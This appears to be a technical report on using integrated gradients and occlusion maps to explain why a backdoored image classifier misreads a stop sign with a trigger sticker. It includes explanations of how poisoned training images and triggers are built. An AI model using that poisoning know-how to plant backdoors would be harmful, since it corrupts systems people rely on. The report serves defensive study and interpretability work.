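# Integrated gradients and occlusion maps for inspecting how poisoned images change a classifier's decision

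## How a poisoned image changes a classifier's answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as stop sign, speed-limit sign or warning sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images, so anyone who can slip altered examples into the training set can change what the network learns. A backdoor is a rule learned in this way that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark or pattern, called the trigger. The classifier works normally on other pictures. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

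Integrated gradients and occlusion maps both score the parts of a picture by how much they affect the classifier's answer. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as the picture fades in from a reference image. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. Researchers also use both methods on ordinary predictions, but they are particularly appealing for studying backdoors because the wrong answer is caused by something specific that the attacker put into the picture, which a good map should mark.

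### From pixels to an answer

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. Stanford CS231n (2025), a set of lecture slides on computer vision, uses the example of a colour image that is 32 pixels by 32. Each pixel has a value for red, green and blue, so the image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier takes in these numbers and returns ten scores, one for each class.

The classifier computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero). The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class c is e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k), where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. The classifier's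 answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels on the training images. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss, but it does not check whether the labels are correct.

### One stop sign, from poisoning to the wrong answer

In the classic case, from *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and added the altered copies to the training set.

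The pasting follows a simple formula, which Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, use for their own triggers:

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·D

Here x is the original image, D is the trigger pattern and M is the mask, a grid with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pattern replaces pixels where M is 1 and leaves them unchanged where M is 0. For the yellow square, M is 1 inside a small square at the foot of the sign and 0 everywhere else.

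Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the training loss as the loss on the clean images plus the loss on the poisoned ones. The same weights therefore have to give "stop" for ordinary stop signs and "speed limit" for stop signs with a yellow square. Only the square reliably distinguishes the two groups, so the loss falls fastest if the network learns to detect yellow squares as well as signs. Gu and colleagues found traces of such a detector in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons were active when the trigger was present and silent otherwise.

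The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Average accuracy on clean images was only slightly lower than that of a network trained without poisoned images (89.3% versus 90.0%), but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

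### Why a few images are enough

An attack can succeed even when only a tiny share of the training images is poisoned. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000, or about one in 12,000, and reached an attack success rate above 90%.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, attribute this to repetition. The features that mark a picture as "bird" vary widely with species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it. In a toy problem with 500 training points in each of three classes, ten poisoned points gave an attack success rate of 92%, and a hundred gave 99%. Clean accuracy was close to 91% in both cases.

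In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a model with a single quadratic neuron to find how strong a trigger must be as the share of poisoned images shrinks. An attacker who poisons a hundred times fewer images needs a trigger ten times stronger if the model cannot adapt its internal features to the data, but only a little over three times stronger if it can, because the neuron becomes a trigger detector. The change in clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so accuracy tests have very little to detect. A single neuron is much simpler than a real classifier, but networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, three standard sets of small images, also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features. Across the 11,120 backdoored models in *SoK*, the size of the trigger influenced the attack more than the share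 of poisoned images did. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) contains a proof that one poisoned sample can suffice for the kinds of model in its title.

### Two things with one name

Papers use "poisoned image" to mean two different things. Chen and colleagues call them the "poisoning sample" and the "backdoor instance"; this report uses "poisoned training image" and "triggered image".

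A poisoned training image has a label and changes the classifier by shifting its weights during training. The label need not be wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the image and leaves a plausible label on it. A triggered image is shown to the model after training, when the weights are fixed, so the trigger changes only the model's answer to that image. The Post-it photograph is a triggered image that was never in a training set.

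Integrated gradients and occlusion explain the model's output on a triggered image. For comparison, a researcher needs the same image without the trigger. If the researcher added the trigger digitally, they already have the exact original. If the trigger is a physical object, such as a Post-it note, the best available substitute is a second photograph taken after removing it, and the light or the camera may have shifted between the two photographs.

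### Kinds of trigger

The yellow square is the easiest case for a map. Attackers have other options:

- A patch is a small opaque mark in one place, like the yellow square.
- A faint blend mixes a pattern weakly into the whole image. With M at 0.2 everywhere, a red pixel of (180, 30, 40) under a yellow pattern of (255, 220, 0) becomes (195, 68, 32), which is still red.
- An image-specific pattern is different in every picture. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), a neural network hides a message in each image and leaves a different faint trace each time.
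- A warp or colour filter transforms the picture and adds no mark. *WaNet* (2021) uses a slight, smooth bending of the image that people rarely notice; a sepia tone can serve too.
- A natural object is part of the scene. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings on real faces, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) showed that public image collections already contain objects that can play this part once an attacker changes the labels.

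The stamping formula with a fixed M and D describes the patch and the blend, but not the warp. A warp moves pixels, so there is no small masked area for a map to highlight.

A trigger may also work only under certain conditions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoored models that a US intelligence research programme built to test detectors. In some of them, a coloured polygon changed the answer only on one class of sign, only in one part of the image, or only when it was red. To tie the trigger to one class of sign, the team also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of polygon and sign.

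### The change to be explained

Suppose the stop sign gives the following outputs without and with the yellow square. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin, logit | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Clean twin, probability | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Triggered image, logit | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Triggered image, probability | 1.8% | 98.1% | 0.1% |

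The logit of the target class, speed limit, rises by 6, and the logit of the true class, stop, falls by 3. A map of the backdoor has to account for both differences, because an edit that brings the speed-limit logit back down but leaves the stop logit at 5 undoes only part of what the trigger did. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) bases its measurements on the same two differences. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still recognisably a stop sign, so its octagon keeps contributing to the stop logit. Subtracting one image's logit from the other's removes that contribution and leaves the effect of the trigger.

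Logits are easier to interpret here than probabilities. In the table, the yellow square does not change the warning logit, but the probability of "warning" drops by more than half because softmax divides by a larger total.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect a large shift. Suppose a linear classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least τ, meaning that the logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by at least τ. The classifier must then favour "stop" over "speed limit" by at least τ on the clean stop sign, and "speed limit" over "stop" by at least τ on the same image with the trigger. Because the trigger's contribution is added to the logits in a linear model, it has to move the gap between them by at least 2τ. In the table, the gap moves by 9, from 5 in favour of "stop" to 4 in favour of "speed limit". The bound does not carry over to deep networks,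 which are not linear, but the trigger still has to move their logits all the way from favouring "stop" to favouring "speed limit".

### What people ask of an attribution map

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to one output of the model. The same triggered image therefore has different maps for the speed-limit logit and the stop logit, and only the first relates to why the speed-limit score is high.

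Such a map is meant to show which region of an image drove the classifier's answer. When researchers plant the trigger themselves, they know where it is, so Lin and colleagues check the map against the trigger's known location.

A striking hot spot on one misread sign does not by itself show that the model has a backdoor, which is a rule that holds across many images. The hot spot could have other causes. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout their programme, often because a detector had picked up the ordinary errors of a badly trained network. They also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from unpoisoned data, such as linking cows with grass. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature "largely artificial" unless one makes extra assumptions about the attack. Methods that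 do test for a backdoor examine the model as a whole. For each class, *MM-BD* searches for the input that puts that class furthest ahead of its rivals, and it raises an alarm if one class can get abnormally far ahead. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that this can miss a backdoor when a non-target class with strong features of its own scores as high as the target class, which then no longer stands out.

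An attribution map scores only the pixels of the image being classified. Finding the training images that caused the answer takes a different tool, called data attribution. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) includes a test on CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the training images, 50 per class, carried a 3 × 3 black-and-white grid in the bottom-right corner and a false label. Given a triggered image, the new method retrieved the responsible training images almost perfectly, while older methods based on estimating each image's influence struggled. There are no poisoned training images to retrieve when attackers plant the backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model, which Abbasi and colleagues also describe.

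## Integrated gradients on a triggered image, step by step

The obvious way to score the pixels of the stop sign with the yellow square is by their gradients. The gradient for a pixel value is the rate at which the speed-limit logit changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the gradient for that value is 3. Software computes the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through the layers, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights.

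### Why the gradient can vanish

A gradient only describes small changes to the image as it stands, and a network that is very sure of its answer may not react to small changes. Take a model with two inputs, trigger brightness t and object brightness o, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Its logit for the target class is

f(t, o) = 10·min(1, 2t) + o

The trigger's contribution rises until t reaches 0.5 and then stays at 10. On a triggered image with t = 1 and o = 1, the logit is 11, and 10 of that comes from the trigger. Dimming the trigger slightly doesn't change the logit, so the gradient for t is 0, while the gradient for o is 1. A map of plain gradients would mark the object and leave the trigger blank.

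This flattening is called saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an even smaller example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. They argue that if an image and a reference image differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score, a requirement that plain gradients fail.

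Softmax shrinks the gradient further. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that the gradient of a class's probability p contains the gradient of its logit multiplied by p(1 − p). For the triggered stop sign in the earlier table, p is 0.981 and the multiplier is 0.019, so even a pixel with a strong effect on the logit barely changes the probability.

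### Fading the image in from black

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the reference image, called the baseline and often all black, to the real one. The score of pixel value i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

Here x is the image, x' is the baseline and f is the output to be explained. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. With a black baseline, α = 0.5 gives the image at half brightness. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the bracket in front multiplies it by the pixel's change in value from baseline to image.

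In the two-input model, t and o both equal α along the path from black. The gradient for t is 20 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so it averages 10. The trigger input t therefore gets a score of 10, which now matches its contribution to the output. The gradient for o is 1 throughout, so o gets a score of 1.

A computer cannot take the gradient at infinitely many points, so it averages over a limited number of steps. Four steps, each at the middle of its quarter of the path, are enough here:

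| α | Gradient for t | Gradient for o |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 10 | 1 |

Using too few steps or placing the points badly can make the attributions inaccurate. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the end of each step. With three steps, the points are α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and only the first falls on the steep part, so t's attribution is 6.7 instead of 10. On real networks, they found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

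### Completeness

The scores of 10 and 1 add up to 11, which is the logit on the triggered image (11) minus the logit on the black image (0). This always happens when the integral is exact, and the property is called completeness:

Σ IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x')

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x') by the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path from x' to x. When α increases by a tiny amount dα, pixel value i moves by (x_i − x'_i)·dα, and the output changes by that movement times the gradient, summed over all pixels. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x'), and grouping them by pixel gives the scores. ReLU puts kinks in the function, but the result still holds as long as the function has no jumps and the kinks take up no length of the path.

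Completeness gives a way to check whether there are enough steps. In the three-step calculation, the scores add up to 7.7, but the true difference is 11. This gap of 3.3 means the calculation needs more steps. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) used 500 steps and suggested judging the gap relative to the size of the output. Even when the gap is small, individual scores can be wrong, because errors on different pixels can cancel in the sum.

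Completeness also doesn't show that the map is right about the trigger. Scores of 1 for the trigger and 10 for the object would also add up to 11. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added requirements, such as equal scores for inputs that play identical roles, and argued that only their method met them all. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument with four sets of requirements. Within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets each set. These results concern how to divide up the change from a given baseline. The user still has to pick the baseline, and a bad choice can hide a trigger completely.

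### A black trigger on a black baseline

Suppose the attacker uses a black sticker. Let b be the brightness of one of its pixels, and suppose the pixel adds 10(1 − b) to the target logit, so it contributes most when it is black. In the triggered image, b = 0 and the pixel adds 10.

With a black baseline, the pixel stays at 0, so the bracket in the formula is 0 and the score is 0 whatever the gradient. With a white baseline, the pixel goes from 1 to 0. The bracket is −1 and the gradient is −10, so the score is 10.

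Completeness holds both times. The black baseline already contains the black sticker, so the model already gives it the full 10, and there is no change to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so running this one through the classifier first would show that it is unsuitable. Real backdoors can still pass that check, though. If the network responds to a black square only when it is on a sign, an all-black image scores near zero and the sticker's pixels still get an attribution of 0.

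The problem also affects triggers that are not black. A yellow pixel with values (255, 220, 0) has no blue, so with a black baseline its blue value always scores 0, even if the network recognises the sticker partly by its lack of blue. In a black-and-white grid, only the white cells can get nonzero scores.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single colour, and each has a weakness of its own:

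- The maximum-distance baseline moves every pixel value to the extreme farthest from it, so a black sticker starts out white. The result looks rather like a photographic negative and still contains a lot of information about the image.
- A blurred copy of the image is a more intuitive picture of missing information. But pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred, so a plain yellow square would score mainly along its edges unless the blur is wide.
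- Random noise has no one colour to which it is blind, but any given pixel may happen to start close to its final value.

They do not identify a best baseline, but the choice has a large effect. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a map scores higher if the model's output depends heavily on the pixels the map ranks highest. With the same network and photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.156 from an all-zero image, 0.272 from an image of the average colour and 0.304 from a blurred copy.

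### The clean twin as baseline

A researcher who stamped the trigger on digitally can also use the clean twin, the untouched original, as the baseline. In the notation of the stamping formula, the path from the twin to the triggered image is

(1 − αM)·x + αM·D

where x is now the clean image. This is the same stop sign throughout, with a sticker that gradually becomes opaque. No other baseline asks so directly what the trigger did. In the two-input model, the twin has t = 0 and o = 1, so the trigger scores 10 and the object 0. For the stop sign in the earlier table, the scores add up to exactly 6 for the speed-limit logit and −3 for the stop logit, which are the changes the trigger caused.

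The map shows a crisp square with nothing around it, but it would have that outline for any network, even one with random weights. The two images are identical outside the square, so x_i − x'_i is 0 there and so is the score. The outline is the mask M, which the researcher supplied, so its sharpness doesn't show whether integrated gradients can locate a trigger. The map adds only how the total of 6, already given in the table, divides among the pixels inside the square.

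A better test of location is to compute one map for the triggered image and one for the twin, both from the same black baseline, and subtract the twin's map from the triggered image's. The baseline's output cancels, so the differences still add up to 6, but a pixel on the octagon can now have a non-zero difference if the sticker changes how the network responds to it. The subtraction can also recover the black sticker. If the pixel underneath has brightness 0.6 in the twin, its score is 0.6 × (−10) = −6 there and 0 in the triggered image. The difference is 6, exactly what the sticker added by replacing that pixel.

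These steps require an identical image without the trigger, which an investigator seldom has. For example, someone who finds a misread sign in a car's camera footage has only the triggered image. A second photograph of the sign without the sticker is a poor baseline because any change in lighting or camera position can give nearly every pixel a nonzero attribution. Painting over the suspicious patch to make a baseline would require the investigator to decide in advance where the trigger is.

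The nearest practical substitute is a clean image from another class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) describes this approach for microscope slides. To explain why a model found a tumour, the baseline consists of patches from slides without one. The equivalent for the misread sign would be a photograph of another stop sign. This removes part of what stop signs have in common from the map, but differences in background, angle and weather remain alongside the sticker.

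### Which output to explain

The formula works for any output f. For a backdoor, the natural choices are the target logit, the logit of the true class, or the difference between the two. Integrated gradients is linear in f, so if both maps use the same baseline, the map of the difference is the speed-limit map minus the stop map. With the clean twin as baseline, the scores in the difference map add up to 6 − (−3) = 9.

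The difference map addresses why the model answered "speed limit" instead of "stop", but it merges two effects. A sticker that covers the letters on the sign lowers the stop logit, even in a clean network, while a trigger raises the speed-limit logit. Both effects appear as positive scores in the difference map, so telling them apart requires a separate map for each logit. Yang and colleagues found that, on backdoored models, integration methods did about as well with a contrastive output, which compares the chosen class with its rivals, as with a single class.

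The other decision is whether to use logits or probabilities. Integrating along a path reduces the softmax problem, because p usually passes through 0.5 along the way, where the multiplier p(1 − p) is 0.25. But once the classifier is nearly certain, the probability barely changes as the trigger gets stronger. If a stronger sticker raised the speed-limit logit in the table from 9 to 15, the probability would rise by less than two percentage points, from 98.1% to almost 100%. The logit reflects the full increase, and Yang and colleagues got better results with logits for this family of methods.

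### Turning the scores into a picture

Each pixel of a colour image has three scores, one per colour channel. Most software adds them up and then plots either the signed total or its absolute value. The sign shows whether the pixel raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline. Suppose two neighbouring pixels score +5 and −4. Together they account for a change of 1, but both appear bright in an absolute-value map, and the plotted numbers no longer add up to the change in output. Signed scores are the natural choice for finding what raised the target logit, and Yang and colleagues also keep the signs for integration methods.

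The colour scale can also hide a small trigger. Sturmfels and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest too dim to see. This is sensible for a large photograph, but a 3 × 3 trigger in a 32 × 32 image covers only nine of 1,024 pixels, just under 1%. If those nine have the highest scores, the cap lowers them all to roughly the eleventh-highest score, which belongs to the background. The trigger may then look no brighter than the strongest noise, so uncapped scores are better for finding small triggers.

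Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report theirs along with the map. For integrated gradients on a suspected backdoor, that means reporting at least the baseline, the path, the explained output, the number of steps and the treatment of signs.

### Variants that change the path or the baseline

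Completeness holds for any smooth path from the baseline to the image, not just a straight one. The scores always have the same total, but different paths may divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets the whole change of 1. If x₁ moves first and x₂ second, the output rises only during the second move, so x₂ gets the whole change. Averaging over both orders gives each input half. They call a preference for one result over another "somewhat subjective". In the brightness example, the path makes no difference because the contributions of t and o add.

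Left-IG, from Miglani and colleagues, stops the integral once the output has made most of its rise, for example 90%, because the flat part of the path adds noise in real networks. Across 2,500 ImageNet images, three networks reached the 90% mark at an average α between 0.28 and 0.49. The scores from the rest of the path add up to only a tenth of the change in output, but their overall magnitude was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. Large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum but remain in the picture as speckle. Left-IG did somewhat better than the full integral in a pixel-removal test on all three networks, but it also discards some real contributions. In the brightness example, it stops at α = 0.47. The trigger is left with a score of 9.4, and the object with less than half its score because it contributes steadily along the whole path.

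Guided IG keeps the same endpoints but takes a different path between them. At each step it changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically a tenth of them, bringing them closer to their final values. This steers the path away from regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared the maps with regions that people had marked. On ImageNet photographs, agreement (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.655 to 0.712 for one network. On retinal scans it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, and rose to 0.863 only when they forced the path to rejoin the straight line at 20 points. Neither test involved a trigger. A black trigger pixel on a black baseline still scores 0 with both Guided IG and Left-IG, because its value never changes along the path.

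Adversarial gradient integration, from *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021), uses no fixed baseline. For each rival class, it changes the image step by step in the direction that most raises that class's output, until the model changes its answer. It collects the gradients of the original answer along the way and adds up the maps for several rivals. On the triggered stop sign, one of these paths would lead to an altered image that the model calls "stop". A black sticker can receive a score with this method because the steps may brighten it. But the altered image can differ from the original by a tiny, carefully designed pattern, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn against such baselines because the pattern can leave artefacts in the map. When there are many classes, the method samples the rivals at random (20 in the ImageNet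 experiments), which Yang and colleagues blame for its instability. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) tested these three variants on backdoored models and proposed another, which adds noise and a second copy of the baseline along the path.

Integrated gradients can also be computed along straight paths from many baselines and then averaged. *FRInGe* (2026) lists this among the standard ways to make a map less dependent on one arbitrary reference. Expected gradients, one version of this method, uses images drawn from the training data as baselines. For the black trigger pixel, a baseline of brightness b' gives a score of 10b', so baselines spread evenly between black and white give an average of 5. That is half the score from a white baseline, while a black baseline gives zero. If the investigator draws baselines from the poisoned training set, some will already contain the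 trigger and lower its score, but this matters little when only a small share of the images is poisoned. The average also needs more samples to converge than a single path does.

Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on a network with a planted shortcut. They altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner indicated the class, and the trained network was over 99% accurate. The expected gradients maps highlighted the corner, not the digit. The researchers then removed the corner patch from the test images and confirmed that the network had relied on it.

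## Occlusion maps on a triggered image, step by step

Integrated gradients calculates the sticker's effect from the network's gradients. An occlusion map measures it more directly, by covering one piece of the picture at a time with a plain patch called the occluder.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a grey square to find out whether a network was recognising an object or only its surroundings. At each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the network's top label. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the top label to "tennis ball".

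On a triggered image the steps are the same, but the output to watch is the target logit:

1. Run the classifier on the stop sign with the yellow square and note the logits.
2. Lay a grey occluder, say 32 pixels by 32, over the top-left corner of the image and run the classifier again.
3. Move the occluder 16 pixels to the right and repeat, row by row, until it has passed over the whole image.
4. Score each position by how far the speed-limit logit fell.

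Sarpong and Commey write the score of a patch p as

φ_p(x) = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

where x is here the triggered image and f the speed-limit logit. A positive score means that the region was holding the logit up. To turn the scores into a picture, one can give each pixel the average score of the windows that covered it. With these settings most pixels lie under four windows, so the picture is much coarser than a map from integrated gradients.

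Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities, but logits are the better choice for occlusion maps of triggered images too. If a window covers part of the yellow square and the speed-limit logit falls from 9 to 7, a third of the trigger's effect is gone, but the probability falls only from 98.1% to 87.6%.

### Why the true class matters too

A fall in the target logit doesn't show that the window has found the trigger. A big grey square can upset a network wherever it lands, and an upset network may lower several logits at once. The logit of the true class helps to tell these cases apart. Here are some invented results for the triggered stop sign:

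| Region covered | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 2 | Speed limit |
| Yellow square | 7 | 3 | 2 | Stop |
| Lettering | 2 | 6 | 2 | Speed limit |
| Sky | 5 | 9 | 2 | Speed limit |

Covering the lettering lowers the speed-limit and stop logits by 3 each, so "speed limit" stays ahead by 4. The network has probably just lost some of its evidence that there is a sign in the picture. A map of the speed-limit logit alone would make the lettering look fairly important to the wrong answer, since covering it lowers that logit half as much as covering the yellow trigger square does. The stop logit rises only when the window covers the trigger.

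The stop logit rises to 7 rather than the clean twin's 8 because the occluder is bigger than the trigger and hides a bit of the sign. If the attacker put the sticker on top of the letters, covering it with grey will not bring the letters back, and the stop logit may hardly rise. A rise in the true class's logit is therefore good evidence that the window has undone the trigger, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that it has not. Recording the top label, as Zeiler and Fergus did, also helps, because if covering a region changes the network's output to "warning", the occluder has caused a new mistake.

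### Counting the runs

For an image n pixels wide, a window of width w and a step (or stride) of s pixels, the number of window positions along one axis is

⌈(n − w)/s⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up, since the last window may have to sit flush with the edge. The formula comes from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which masks images piece by piece to protect classifiers from malicious patches. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel window and a stride of 16, it gives 192/16 + 1 = 13 positions per axis, so the map takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs, plus one for the uncovered image. A stride of 8 raises the 169 to 625, and a stride of 1 raises it to 37,249.

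A coarse occlusion map takes roughly as much computation as integrated gradients with 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Simpler gradient maps need only one pass, so they take far less. When Lin and colleagues timed seven methods, the three that alter the image were all slower than the four that use gradients. The slowest, which blanks out preset groups of pixels, took more than 75 seconds per image on one network. However, occlusion runs don't depend on each other, so software can process many of them at once.

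### When the window misses part of the trigger

A large stride saves runs, but it can leave the trigger sticking out of every window. In the worst case, the trigger starts just one pixel before the next window does, which is s − 1 pixels after the start of the current one. The current window contains all p pixels of the trigger only if it is at least s − 1 + p pixels wide. Complete coverage is therefore certain only if

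w ≥ p + s − 1

With a stride of 16, the window has to be at least 35 pixels wide to guarantee that some position fully covers a trigger 20 pixels wide, so 32 is slightly too small. The trigger can start at 205 places along each axis of a 224-pixel image. A 32-pixel window covers the trigger's full width only if the trigger starts 0 to 12 pixels after the window does, which is true for some window position at 169 of the 205 places, or 82%. (The number of runs is also 169, by coincidence.) The trigger has to fit along both axes, so a randomly placed one is fully covered (169/205)², or about 68%, of the time.

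At the other 32% of positions, the best window covers most of the trigger. Even at the worst position, it hides 18 of the 20 pixels along each axis, leaving 19% of the trigger's area visible. Whether that is enough to cause the wrong answer depends on the network. Lin and colleagues found that a trigger could still cause the wrong answer after they had replaced most of its pixels. In that case, the map would show little even where the window nearly covered the trigger. A 35-pixel window at the same stride would cover a 20-pixel trigger anywhere and still need only 169 runs. Keeping the 32-pixel window and cutting the stride to 13 also works, but takes 256 runs.

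An investigator doesn't usually know p. Lin and colleagues used square triggers 20, 40 and 60 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel window can hide at most 28% of the largest. At a stride of 16, the window must be 75 pixels wide to guarantee covering that trigger. A window that size hides 11% of the image and, if the trigger is small, would also hide much of the sign. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the same trade-off for microscope slides, where large masks can remove several features at once and small ones give noisy, unstable scores. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) also warns that occlusion struggles with both small and large features, although it did well on the paper's patch triggers.

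It makes sense to make maps with several window sizes. If a small window causes a partial drop and a larger one at the same spot causes a much bigger drop, the small window was probably leaving some of the trigger exposed. Lin and colleagues used the default settings. Occlusion did worse on randomly placed triggers than on triggers in a corner, which they attribute to the fixed steps.

### What to put in the window

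A convolutional network requires a value for every pixel, so the occluded region can't be left empty. The score depends on the values used to fill it.

A plain-colour occluder is usually grey or black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) traces the popularity of black to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral, and finds little justification for that rule when only part of an image is masked. With a backdoor, the fill may also look like the trigger. Lin and colleagues' single-target models had grey-scale square triggers, so a grey occluder would be a poor choice for them. It could replace the trigger with a slightly larger grey square, and the target logit might not fall at all. A black occluder over a black sticker changes nothing, so the sticker scores exactly 0, as it does in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

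*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends blurring or inpainting the occluded region, because filling it with a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information and can even add some. But a narrow blur turns a yellow square into a yellow smudge, which may still activate a backdoor that responds to colour.

**Inpainting** uses a second network to fill the window with plausible content based on its surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) built this into three attribution methods. The altered images were more realistic, and the maps located objects better and depended less on the settings. When the window covers the whole yellow square, an inpainter should fill it with the red of the sign, which nearly matches the clean twin. When two columns of yellow stick out, the inpainter may treat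 them as part of the scene and paint the sticker back in, so the coverage rule matters even more for this fill.

An inpainter still produces only one possible fill for the covered region. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, prediction difference analysis, that averages the classifier's output over many plausible fills, but it requires a model of which pixel values are likely given the rest of the image.

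**Clean pixels.** If the clean twin exists, the window can show the twin's pixels. A window over the whole trigger then restores the original photograph, and the speed-limit logit falls by exactly 6. Lin and colleagues favour this for checking maps because it avoids strange-looking images, although a picture with half a sticker may still be unlike the images the network was trained on. Using this method to find the trigger is circular, for the same reason as using the twin as a baseline, but it can show which parts of a known trigger the network's decision depends on.

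### Images unlike any in training

Even a fill that looks nothing like the trigger may produce a picture unlike anything the network saw in training. The logit may then fall because the picture is strange, not because the covered region mattered. This is the main objection to removal tests. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images treated the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed. The first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

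They made the same point with a small linear model in which only four of 16 inputs carried information. Removing the 12 useless inputs first should not have lowered accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly when the model wasn't retrained. With retraining, it held up until they began removing the useful inputs.

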